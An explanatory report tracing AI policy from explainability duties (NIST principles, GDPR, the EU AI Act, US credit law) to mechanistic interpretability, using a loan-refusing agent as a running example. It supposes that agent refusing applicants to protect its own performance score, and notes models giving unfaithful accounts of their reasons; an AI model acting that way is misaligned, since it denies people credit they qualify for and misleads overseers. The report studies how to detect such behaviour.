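# From explainability requirements to mechanistic interpretability in frontier AI policy

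## How does explaining a decision differ from inspecting a model's internals?

An AI system is explainable if someone can account for its outputs to a person, such as a patient who has received a diagnosis or a borrower whom a bank has turned down. Mechanistic interpretability is research that identifies the internal representations and computations that cause a model's behaviour. Early AI policy was mostly about explainability, with policymakers asking organisations to explain their systems' outputs to the people who use the systems or are affected by them. From 2025, governments began to include research into models' internal workings in their national AI plans, with frontier models in mind, which are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. This change is easy to miss because both kinds of work are described as "understanding" AI. However, explaining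 an output to someone is a different task from finding what caused it inside the model, and neither automatically reveals the goals or dispositions that steer a system across many decisions.

### Weights and activations

A neural network does a long series of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. Suppose a neuron receives 0.9 for a loan applicant's debts and 0.3 for income, with weights of 2 and −1. The total is 1.5, which is the neuron's activation for this applicant. After training, the weights stay the same for every applicant, while the activations change with the input. The model's internals are its weights and activations.

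During training, a program adjusts a model's weights in tiny steps until its outputs score well on very many examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A developer can print every weight and record every activation, but the numbers come without labels. The labels "debts" and "income" in the toy neuron above came from outside the neuron, whereas a neuron deep in a language model takes unlabelled inputs from thousands of other neurons.

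Researchers at first hoped to label neurons one at a time. But many neurons each respond to several things with no obvious connection, such as foxes' faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

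In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. He thinks the fox-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, his estimate is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), accepts that the work is important but warns against reading the figures as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. More basically, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that a label for each neuron does not guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron may do something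 quite different in combination with others. Neurons may be easier to label than researchers believed a year ago, but the labels still do not explain what the neurons do together.

### A refused loan: why this output?

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, built on a language model, to decide on loans. The agent reads each application, looks up the credit record, produces an approval score between 0 and 1, and refuses anyone below 0.50. The bank has instructed it to approve applicants who can probably afford the repayments. The bank also gives the agent a performance score, which drops whenever an approved loan goes unpaid but not when the agent refuses someone who would have repaid. One applicant, who has high debts and one missed payment, gets an approval score of 0.40 and is refused.

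Someone investigating the refusal could ask why the agent gave this output, what computation produced it, or what the agent tends to pursue across cases. The applicant will mostly care about the first question. The common tool for answering it is feature attribution, which assigns each entry on the form a share of the output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method called SHAP. It starts from a base value, the output to expect before anyone knows anything about the applicant, and gives each entry a number so that base value and numbers add up to the actual output:

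output = base value + contribution of entry 1 + contribution of entry 2 + …

Suppose the base value is 0.70 and only two entries matter, the debts and the missed payment. The expected score is 0.55 if only the debts are known, 0.65 if only the missed payment is known, and 0.40 if both are known. The effect of each entry depends on which is revealed first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

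| Order | Effect of the debts | Effect of the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 0.70 to 0.55: −0.15 | 0.55 to 0.40: −0.15 |
| Missed payment first | 0.65 to 0.40: −0.25 | 0.70 to 0.65: −0.05 |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The debts lower the model's output by 0.20 and the missed payment lowers it by 0.10, which takes it from 0.70 to 0.40. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive division meets three conditions: the parts sum to the output, an absent entry gets nothing, and an entry's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it as much or more. Exact calculation takes a great deal of computation when there are many entries. Common shortcuts assume that the entries are independent, which is rarely true on a loan form because people with heavy debts also miss more payments.

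*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced an earlier method, LIME. It makes many altered copies of the application, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only black-box access, meaning a model's inputs and outputs. Their explanations are also local, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation can match a model's behaviour around one case without matching it overall.

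Attribution can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. Attribution could likewise show a bank that its loan model relies on postcodes, which the bank would need to know.

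The bank could also ask the agent for its reasons, or read its chain of thought, the intermediate text that many language models write before they answer. The agent might reply that debt payments take up too much of the applicant's income. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that such text is already in sentences and may even mention goals, so nobody has to decode it. But its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the process that produced the output, is uncertain, because models in experiments have given false accounts of their own reasons. A reason that the agent composes after deciding is a post-hoc explanation, and so is a SHAP table. Either can be useful to an applicant without describing the computation.

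### What computation produced the refusal?

More than one mechanism could produce the figures of −0.20 and −0.10. The agent's network might calculate whether the repayments fit within the applicant's income. Or it might match the form against a pattern common among past defaulters, without calculating affordability. If both mechanisms yield the same scores on the same forms, their SHAP values are identical too. The two mechanisms could score an unusual applicant differently, such as one with large debts and much larger savings. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models with identical behaviour may run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

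To tell them apart, researchers need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals as well as its inputs and outputs. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if researchers examine the internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect.

To build a probe, the simplest tool, researchers collect activations from inputs whose content they already know, such as applications with and without heavy debts, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which three neurons average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 while a model handles text about cats. Those numbers define a "cat direction", and later activations close to it suggest that cats are involved again. A probe is only as good as its training examples. Its success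 shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Changing the activations can provide some of that evidence. In work that Chalmers describes on a network trained to play Othello, researchers changed the activations that encoded a black tile on one square so that they encoded a white one, and the network's moves changed to match.

Probes find only what researchers already thought to look for, a limit that sparse autoencoders avoid. Researchers train this kind of separate network to reproduce a model's activations while using very few of its many units at a time, in the hope that each unit will represent one recognisable thing. Chalmers discusses the best-known case, an autoencoder for the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at once. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers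 amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself interpreted them. Barez and colleagues add that many such units may have no causal effect on what the model does.

Circuit tracing follows influence from one internal unit to the next until it reaches the output. The result is a circuit, a map of the components that jointly produce a behaviour. The units often come from an autoencoder or a similar tool, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly through neurons and found that the circuits were about as small. On questions that require identifying a city's state and then that state's capital, they found small groups of neurons that represented the state, and could change the answer by manipulating them.

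For the refused loan, a trace might show that a representation of debts that are high relative to income strengthens a representation of likely default, which pushes the output towards refusal. Suppose researchers then damp the representation of likely default alone, and the approval score rises from 0.40 to 0.58 and the agent approves the loan. That is causal evidence about this one decision, but the trace may not capture the whole mechanism, since other pathways can contribute to the same result. Most current tracing methods also explain a single token (a word or fragment of a word), whereas an agent that reads and weighs records produces many tokens before it decides.

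An answer of this kind would do little for the applicant. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) gives "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a circuit-discovery finding that a developer cannot readily use, let alone an applicant. The paper also notes that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, while many of the most powerful models are proprietary. A bank that rents its model through an online service could run LIME on it but could not trace a circuit.

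### What does the agent tend to pursue?

Even if the attribution and the trace are both correct, the bank still does not know whether its agent is disposed to protect its own performance score at the expense of its instructions. An agent with that disposition would refuse too many people, because only the loans it approves can go unpaid and lower its score.

Feature attribution would almost inevitably miss this, because the scoring rule is the same for every applicant and so is not one of the features among which the method divides the result. If the rule lowers approvals for all applicants, the base value of 0.70 already includes that effect. The trace also can't show whether the agent is following the bank's instructions or protecting its score, because a representation of likely default would be active in both cases.

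The issue is propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, rather than the ability to do so. "Motivation" is shorthand for the goals or dispositions behind such tendencies, and it implies nothing about consciousness. Chalmers argues that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal in this minimal sense, which is to keep the room at 70 degrees.

Testers could look for the disposition from outside by giving the agent 100 borderline applications under the normal rules, then the same 100 with a notice that unpaid loans no longer count against it. If it refuses 62 the first time and 31 the second, the score is evidently affecting its decisions. But the testers would not know which computation produces this effect, and they could not tell our applicant whether she would have been refused regardless of the score. The change might also be innocent, because the agent may be treating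 the scoring rule as a clue to what the bank really wants.

Chalmers distinguishes between representing something and having it as a goal. For example, a system may believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or it may have the goal of their being denied loans. The same concepts could be active in both cases, and he doubts that existing tools can tell the two apart. To train a probe, researchers need examples where they already know the right answer, and nobody has an independent record of a model's goals. Published work doesn't clearly show that sparse autoencoders pick out goals either, although Chalmers does not rule it out. He also suggests that lasting attitudes would be encoded in the weights and momentary ones in the activations. If so, a recording of the activations during one decision could miss a disposition that was inactive at the time.

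Orgad and colleagues nonetheless argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because it concerns what a model optimises for. The loan case gives this claim some support, since outside testing could not rule out either of two explanations for the same behaviour. But the claim is about what assurance would require, and does not show that present methods can provide it.

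### Two words, used inconsistently

Researchers do not agree on how "explainability" differs from "interpretability". For Chalmers, explainability is for ordinary people and interpretability is for theorists. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write that explainability answers "why?" and interpretability, which concerns internal workings, answers "how?". The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) instead assigns "why?" to interpretability and "how?" to explainability. Of the 15 people from industry and academia interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven said the terms were interchangeable, and ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals.

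Official texts, including those from the US standards agency NIST, define their terms in their own ways. The term in a document's title therefore does not reliably show whether its drafters wanted an explanation of a model's output, its computation or its dispositions.

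## What did NIST ask of an explanation?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In September 2021 it published four principles for explanations from AI systems, and in January 2023 it defined "explainability" and "interpretability" in a wider framework for managing AI risks. Both documents are guidance and create no legal duty. One of the four principles, that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, comes close to requiring inspection of a model's internals. Whether a bank or a developer could satisfy this principle without such inspection depends largely on what NIST meant by a system's "process".

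### DARPA's programme for end users

DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already funding research on explainable AI when NIST took up the subject. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) dates the idea for the four-year programme to 2015 and its start to 2017. The goal was to help end users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

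David Gunning, the programme's manager, told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that his team was studying the use of AI to support an analyst and to record the actions of unmanned systems. DARPA's call for proposals, quoted in the online post *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, turned these uses into two challenge problems: picking out events of interest in a mixture of media, and learning to steer an autonomous system through simulated missions. Gunning and Aha describe three strands of work in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*: models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. DARPA wanted the programme to end with a library of software modules that others could use to build explainable systems.

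A programme with this goal has to judge an explanation by its effect on the user. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions users have about such a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Gunning and Aha wrote of "appropriately" trusted systems, so an explanation that led users to rely on a bad system would count as a failure. This test is different from faithfulness. An analyst might learn when an image classifier tends to fail from a simple and partly wrong explanation, but learn nothing from a complete account of the computation.

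### The four principles, in draft and final form

NIST released its first version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), in August 2020. NIST lists 54 submissions in response, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Bank of America, advocacy groups and individual researchers. After a workshop in January 2021, NIST published the final report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), that September. The legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery reprinted the draft principles in *Content Assessment* (2020), which makes it easy to compare the two versions.

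| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "evidence or reason(s) for all outputs" | "evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | "understandable to individual users" | "understandable to the intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation accuracy | "correctly reflects the system's process for generating the output" | Gives the true reason for the output "and/or accurately reflects the system's process" |
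| Knowledge limits | Operates only under the conditions of its design *or* with sufficient confidence | Operates only under the conditions of its design *and* with sufficient confidence |

The explanation principle requires a system to supply some evidence, support or reasoning. Phillips and colleagues state that the principle is independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative or intelligible, so a bank could meet it with a false reason in unreadable jargon. In comments on the draft, Thomas Boggs of the defence contractor Leidos criticised the principle as a yes/no test and suggested replacing it with "completeness" (Boggs, 2020). NIST kept it and left the quality of explanations to the other principles.

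The more important change is the addition of "processes". (The final report's abstract has "outcomes and processes", while the principle itself has the weaker "outputs and/or processes".) NIST defines a process as the procedures, design and workflow that underlie a system, including its documentation and information about the data used to develop it. This is much broader than the computation that turns one loan application into one score. It is also easier to explain, since a bank can document a system's design without understanding what the trained network does.

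An explanation is meaningful if the intended recipient understands it. The same explanation will rarely suit everyone. A developer may want the internal steps for debugging, while an applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. Researchers have tested understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, or by measuring whether explanations help them complete a task. More information does not always help. In one study that Phillips and colleagues cite, participants predicted a less transparent model better than a more transparent one, perhaps because of information overload. The principle sets no minimum level of understanding and leaves the developer to identify the audience.

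The knowledge limits principle concerns cases that a system should decline to judge. A bird classifier should report that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple, and should report low confidence when a bird is too blurred to identify. The draft's "or" apparently allowed a system to give an unreliable answer as long as the question fell within its design, and the change to "and" rules this out. But NIST did not set a confidence threshold, and Phillips and colleagues found so little work on evaluating knowledge limits that they left its measurement out of their review.

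### What commenters asked for and what changed

ITI (2020), a trade association for large technology companies, read the draft as assuming that every AI system must be explainable, and objected. It argued that a medical diagnosis or a mortgage decision needs an explanation, but an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait probably doesn't. It also wanted NIST to drop the word "obligates", call the principles "attributes", and rule out their use for testing or certification.

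NIST conceded the main point when Phillips and colleagues acknowledged that some systems may not need explanations and addressed the principles to systems "intended or required to be explainable". They also dropped the word "obligates". But NIST kept the term "principles" and described them as a roadmap for future measurement and evaluation, which falls well short of the disclaimer ITI wanted.

Other commenters thought the draft too narrow because it defined an output as the result of a query, which fits a credit score better than it fits a robot or a self-driving car. Boggs asked NIST to include actions not prompted by a query. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposed covering the actions that an AI agent takes "in response to a given command or goal". The final definition includes actions and gives the example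 of automated driving, where the output could be the navigation itself. Looking up a credit record could therefore count as an output of the bank's loan agent, along with the refusal. However, the institute's proposal refers to a goal that a person gives the agent, and neither the proposal nor NIST's definition deals with goals that a model might have acquired in training.

ITI and the Future of Life Institute also wanted explanations to cover training data. The institute gave the example of a classifier whose training photographs of cardinals were all low-resolution and taken in summer, while those of a similar species were sharper and taken in winter. Knowing this would help explain why the classifier mistakes a cardinal in the snow for the other species. NIST's definition of a process now allows for this kind of information.

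In one submission, Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), of Carnegie Mellon University and the company Truera, asked for explanations that separate the features driving a prediction from those merely associated with it. They also proposed using "important input and internal factors" to judge whether an explanation is sufficient. NIST did not add a sufficiency test to the meaningful principle, and the final report contains no general requirement to examine factors inside the model.

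### Could the accuracy principle be met from outside?

Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation, which is very close to faithfulness, from the accuracy of a decision. The loan agent might rightly refuse someone who would have defaulted but give a false reason, or wrongly refuse a reliable borrower but accurately describe how it reached that decision.

In the draft, an explanation had to reflect the process that generated the output. In the final wording, it can reflect the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process, where "process" includes design and documentation. Taken literally, this means a bank could comply by accurately describing how it built the agent. The description could mention the agent's performance score, which is part of the system's design, without the bank knowing whether the agent refuses people to protect that score. NIST may not have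 intended to weaken the requirement, because the draft's stricter phrase remains in the final report's abstract.

The bank's harder option is to explain the refusal itself. Phillips and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals among the common methods. Counterfactuals show the applicant what change to the form would have altered the decision. Phillips and colleagues also note that post-hoc methods often need only black-box access.

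Many of the tests for accuracy also use only the model's inputs and outputs. In one, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and measure how much the output changes. In the loan example, SHAP ranked the debts above the missed payment. Leaving out the debts raises the score from 0.40 to 0.65, while leaving out the missed payment raises it only to 0.55, so the ranking is correct. But this test, like SHAP, cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same scores.

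Phillips and colleagues also describe how a developer can cheat by exploiting LIME's use of altered copies. The developer wraps a biased classifier in extra code that behaves normally on real cases and differently on the copies. A bank could refuse real applicants because of their postcodes while scoring LIME's copies on debts alone. LIME would then identify debts as the deciding factor. Phillips and colleagues also cite research showing that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead people.

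Some checks in NIST's review do require white-box access. In one, researchers scrambled the middle layers of an image network and compared the maps of supposedly important pixels before and after. If a map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what those layers had learned. The review also covers TCAV, a method that describes a network's internal state in terms of human concepts such as colour, and "self-interpretable" models, such as small decision trees, which a person can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Phillips and colleagues cite, argues that high-stakes decisions should use self-interpretable models unless someone can prove that none is as accurate as the black box. A bank that uses a language model for such decisions cannot read the model directly.

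A bank could plausibly claim to meet the accuracy principle with black-box evidence alone, and NIST set no threshold that would rule this out. Phillips and colleagues allow for "flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics" because a short explanation can be right for its audience while leaving out most of the detail. When NIST announced the draft, its lead author, Jonathon Phillips, said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

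NIST's wording can be read more strictly, though it does not require this, to mean that an explanation must match the computation that produced the output. Checking that for a language model would take evidence from its weights and activations. On either reading, the explanation is about an output or how a system works in general. An explanation of one refusal could be accurate and still not reveal what the agent tends to pursue across thousands of refusals.

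### How well do people explain themselves?

NIST also asked whether people meet the four principles when they explain their own decisions, and concluded that they mostly do not. The evidence that people's explanations are accurate is particularly weak. In studies of "choice blindness", participants misremember what they chose and then give reasons for selections they never made. People are also inaccurate when they report which facial features they used to identify someone. Phillips and colleagues take this and similar research to suggest that people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards, which would make many human explanations post-hoc.

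Having to explain a decision can even make it worse. People are generally bad at detecting lies when asked to judge explicitly, but can do better on tasks that test their judgement indirectly. Experts don't reliably make themselves understood either. According to research cited in the report, most types of explanation that forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or easy to misunderstand. People do somewhat better at recognising their knowledge limits. They estimate their own ability poorly, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts better than chance whether it is right.

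Boggs praised the comparison with human performance for exposing a double standard, in which people expect AI to give explanations that they often cannot give themselves. The Future of Life Institute worried that readers would take human performance as good enough, and asked NIST to state that it was a baseline and "not threshold of acceptability". The final report still calls human performance a benchmark and does not include that warning.

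The institute had the better argument. Evidence that people explain themselves badly is no reason to accept equally bad explanations from a bank's software, especially since the bank may use it on far more applicants than any loan officer would see. Someone with white-box access can also record every activation in a model during a decision, which nobody can do for all the activity in a loan officer's brain. The recording is hard to interpret, but it offers a way to check the model's stated reasons that we don't have for the officer's.

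### The definitions of 2023

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, which Congress had directed NIST to produce. It lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and defines the two words separately:

- Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation".
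- Interpretability is "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes".

The framework adds that transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made it and what the decision means to the user.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the terms in nearly the opposite way, since they study mechanisms, although the review *Explain To Decide* divides the questions as NIST does. NIST has not been entirely consistent. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues called a decision tree "self-interpretable" because a person could read the model itself, which has more to do with its mechanism than with the meaning of its output.

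NIST had been moving towards the later definitions for some time. In a draft taxonomy of AI risks, NIST (2021) tied explainability to whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability to whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. It classed both as matters of how people perceive AI systems. NIST kept some of this outlook in its 2023 framework, which assumes that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context.

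A bank that wanted to improve interpretability in NIST's sense could start by telling the applicant why the agent had refused her. To improve explainability, it would describe how the agent works, in terms suited to the listener's role, knowledge and skill. Even this falls well short of mechanistic interpretability, because a "representation of the mechanisms" might be a simple diagram of the steps from application to decision, and the definition does not require anyone to test the diagram by intervening on the model's activations. A reader who searches the framework for "interpretability" to find support for inspecting models would find mostly advice on communicating with users.

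The definitions have not changed since. NIST added a profile on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026, but these only supplement the framework. As of August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carried a notice that a revision was in progress. The notice mentions that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those instructions concerns explainability or interpretability. NIST has stopped updating its web page on explainability research, *AI Research* (2020), where it had promised a guide to the field's confusing terminology.

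## Which laws require an explanation, and of what?

NIST's principles and definitions are not legally binding. A bank that refuses a loan may still have an explanation duty, a legal obligation to account for an automated decision or output. The EU, the United States and South Korea all have laws imposing such duties that cover lending, but they differ in who must explain and how much.

| Law | Who must explain, and to whom | What they must explain | When it applies to lending |
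|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 (EU) | The organisation in charge of the personal data, to the person concerned | The logic of an automated decision and its likely consequences | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | The provider of a high-risk system, to the organisation using it | How to interpret the output and use it properly | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice, from 2 December 2027 |
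| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The lender, to the applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal | Since the 1970s |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | The business that supplies or uses high-impact AI, to the people affected | The result, the main criteria and an overview of the training data | Since 22 January 2026 |

None of these laws expressly requires anyone to examine a model's weights or activations. But several require the explanation to be true, and a bank that uses a language model may struggle to show this from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Regulators have published guidance on some of these laws, which can influence how a court reads a duty but does not create one.

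### The GDPR and a disputed right

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. In our example, the controller is the bank.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank can still fully automate a lending decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant have a person at the bank intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

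Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and expected consequences. Article 13 covers data the bank collects from the applicant herself, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. Under Article 15, she can ask for the same information.

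None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only Recital 71 does, listing the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. A recital is part of a law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but is not itself binding.

Legal scholars therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. According to Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Goodman and Flaxman, and also Selbst and Powles, argued that it does, because the duty to give meaningful information and the required safeguards together amount to such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the binding text creates only a narrower right to be informed that automated decision-making exists and how it works in general. The narrower right would let the bank tell every applicant only that its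 agent considers debts, income and payment history, whereas a right to explanation would require it to tell our applicant what counted against her.

*Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) notes that the wording leaves unclear whether the explanation should come before or after the decision. Articles 13 and 15 use identical words but can apply at different times. The bank gives an Article 13 notice when it collects an applicant's data, before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe the system. An applicant can make an Article 15 request after being refused.

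EU data protection authorities advised in guidelines that people need clear information rather than a complex mathematical account of the algorithm. The guidelines covered the style of an explanation but did not specify what it should explain.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute in favour of a right to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

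The agency had produced the score, but the phone operator had turned her down. The score could still count as an automated decision because of a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court had held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. That ruling did not settle how much the person scored can find out about the logic behind it, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out.

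Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain to CK the logic behind her score. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the decision on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further.

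CK challenged the council's refusal in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company owed her. The expert said the company had to disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said it should supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. She had good reason to check, because the information disclosed to her indicated good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the original refusal.

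The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a result such as a credit profile (quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which data the company used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), simply handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, but it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

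Our bank could provide that last kind of information with black-box access. If it reruns the application without the missed payment and the score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, it can tell the applicant that she would have passed the threshold of 0.50. But the rerun would not be evidence that the agent had calculated whether she could afford the repayments. The words "actually applied" rule out a clear but false account, but they don't specify how a bank should check its account of a language model. A cautious bank could reduce the risk of giving a false account by claiming less.

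The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A regulator may therefore see a formula that is withheld from the applicant. But this procedure concerns information that a company already has, and it does not oblige a bank to carry out new research on its model.

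### The AI Act's two duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires the provider of a system to design it so that the deployer, the organisation that uses it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply the deployer with instructions covering matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. These must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capability to provide information that helps explain its output. The applicant receives nothing under this article. If the bank built the loan agent on a rented language model, it is both provider and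 deployer, and the instructions are for its own staff.

*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, is the one that helps the applicant. Under it, a person significantly affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and the person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

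Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

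Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the postponement does not mention it. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, although a court could disagree.

The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank that launches its agent in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore owe applicants no explanation under Article 86, though it would still have its duties under the GDPR.

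Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by the research programme AlgoSoc, it adds limited value after the Court's broad reading of Article 22. Article 86 could still matter where a human makes the decision. Suppose a loan officer considers the agent's score as one factor among several. The decision is then not solely automated, and if the officer does not draw strongly on the score, Article 22 probably does not apply. Article 86 could still apply, because the bank has used the system's output.

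### What practitioners make of the wording

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, contacted 50 candidates and interviewed eight people in Europe about how explainability methods fit the AI Act. The interviews took place between December 2024 and March 2025. The eight included a data engineer and two researchers in explainable AI, along with people working in law, consulting, sales and management.

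The interviewees mostly agreed that an explanation has to suit its audience, and several complained that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. One described the attribution method SHAP as too technical for most end users. Three doubted that many organisations have staff who can apply such tools. Two reported a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, which researchers such as Cynthia Rudin dispute. As remedies, interviewees suggested writing rules for each sector, pairing accurate models with simpler explainers, and setting up supervised sandboxes where companies could test ways of complying.

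They mainly worried that vague wording would encourage companies to produce superficial explanations just to comply. These eight people were predicting the effect of duties that did not yet apply, and the study did not observe any company trying to comply. Their prediction is plausible, though, because the bank can easily produce a SHAP table and Article 13 contains no test for whether the table is good enough.

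### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of a completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose a credit score that it used and the key factors behind that score.

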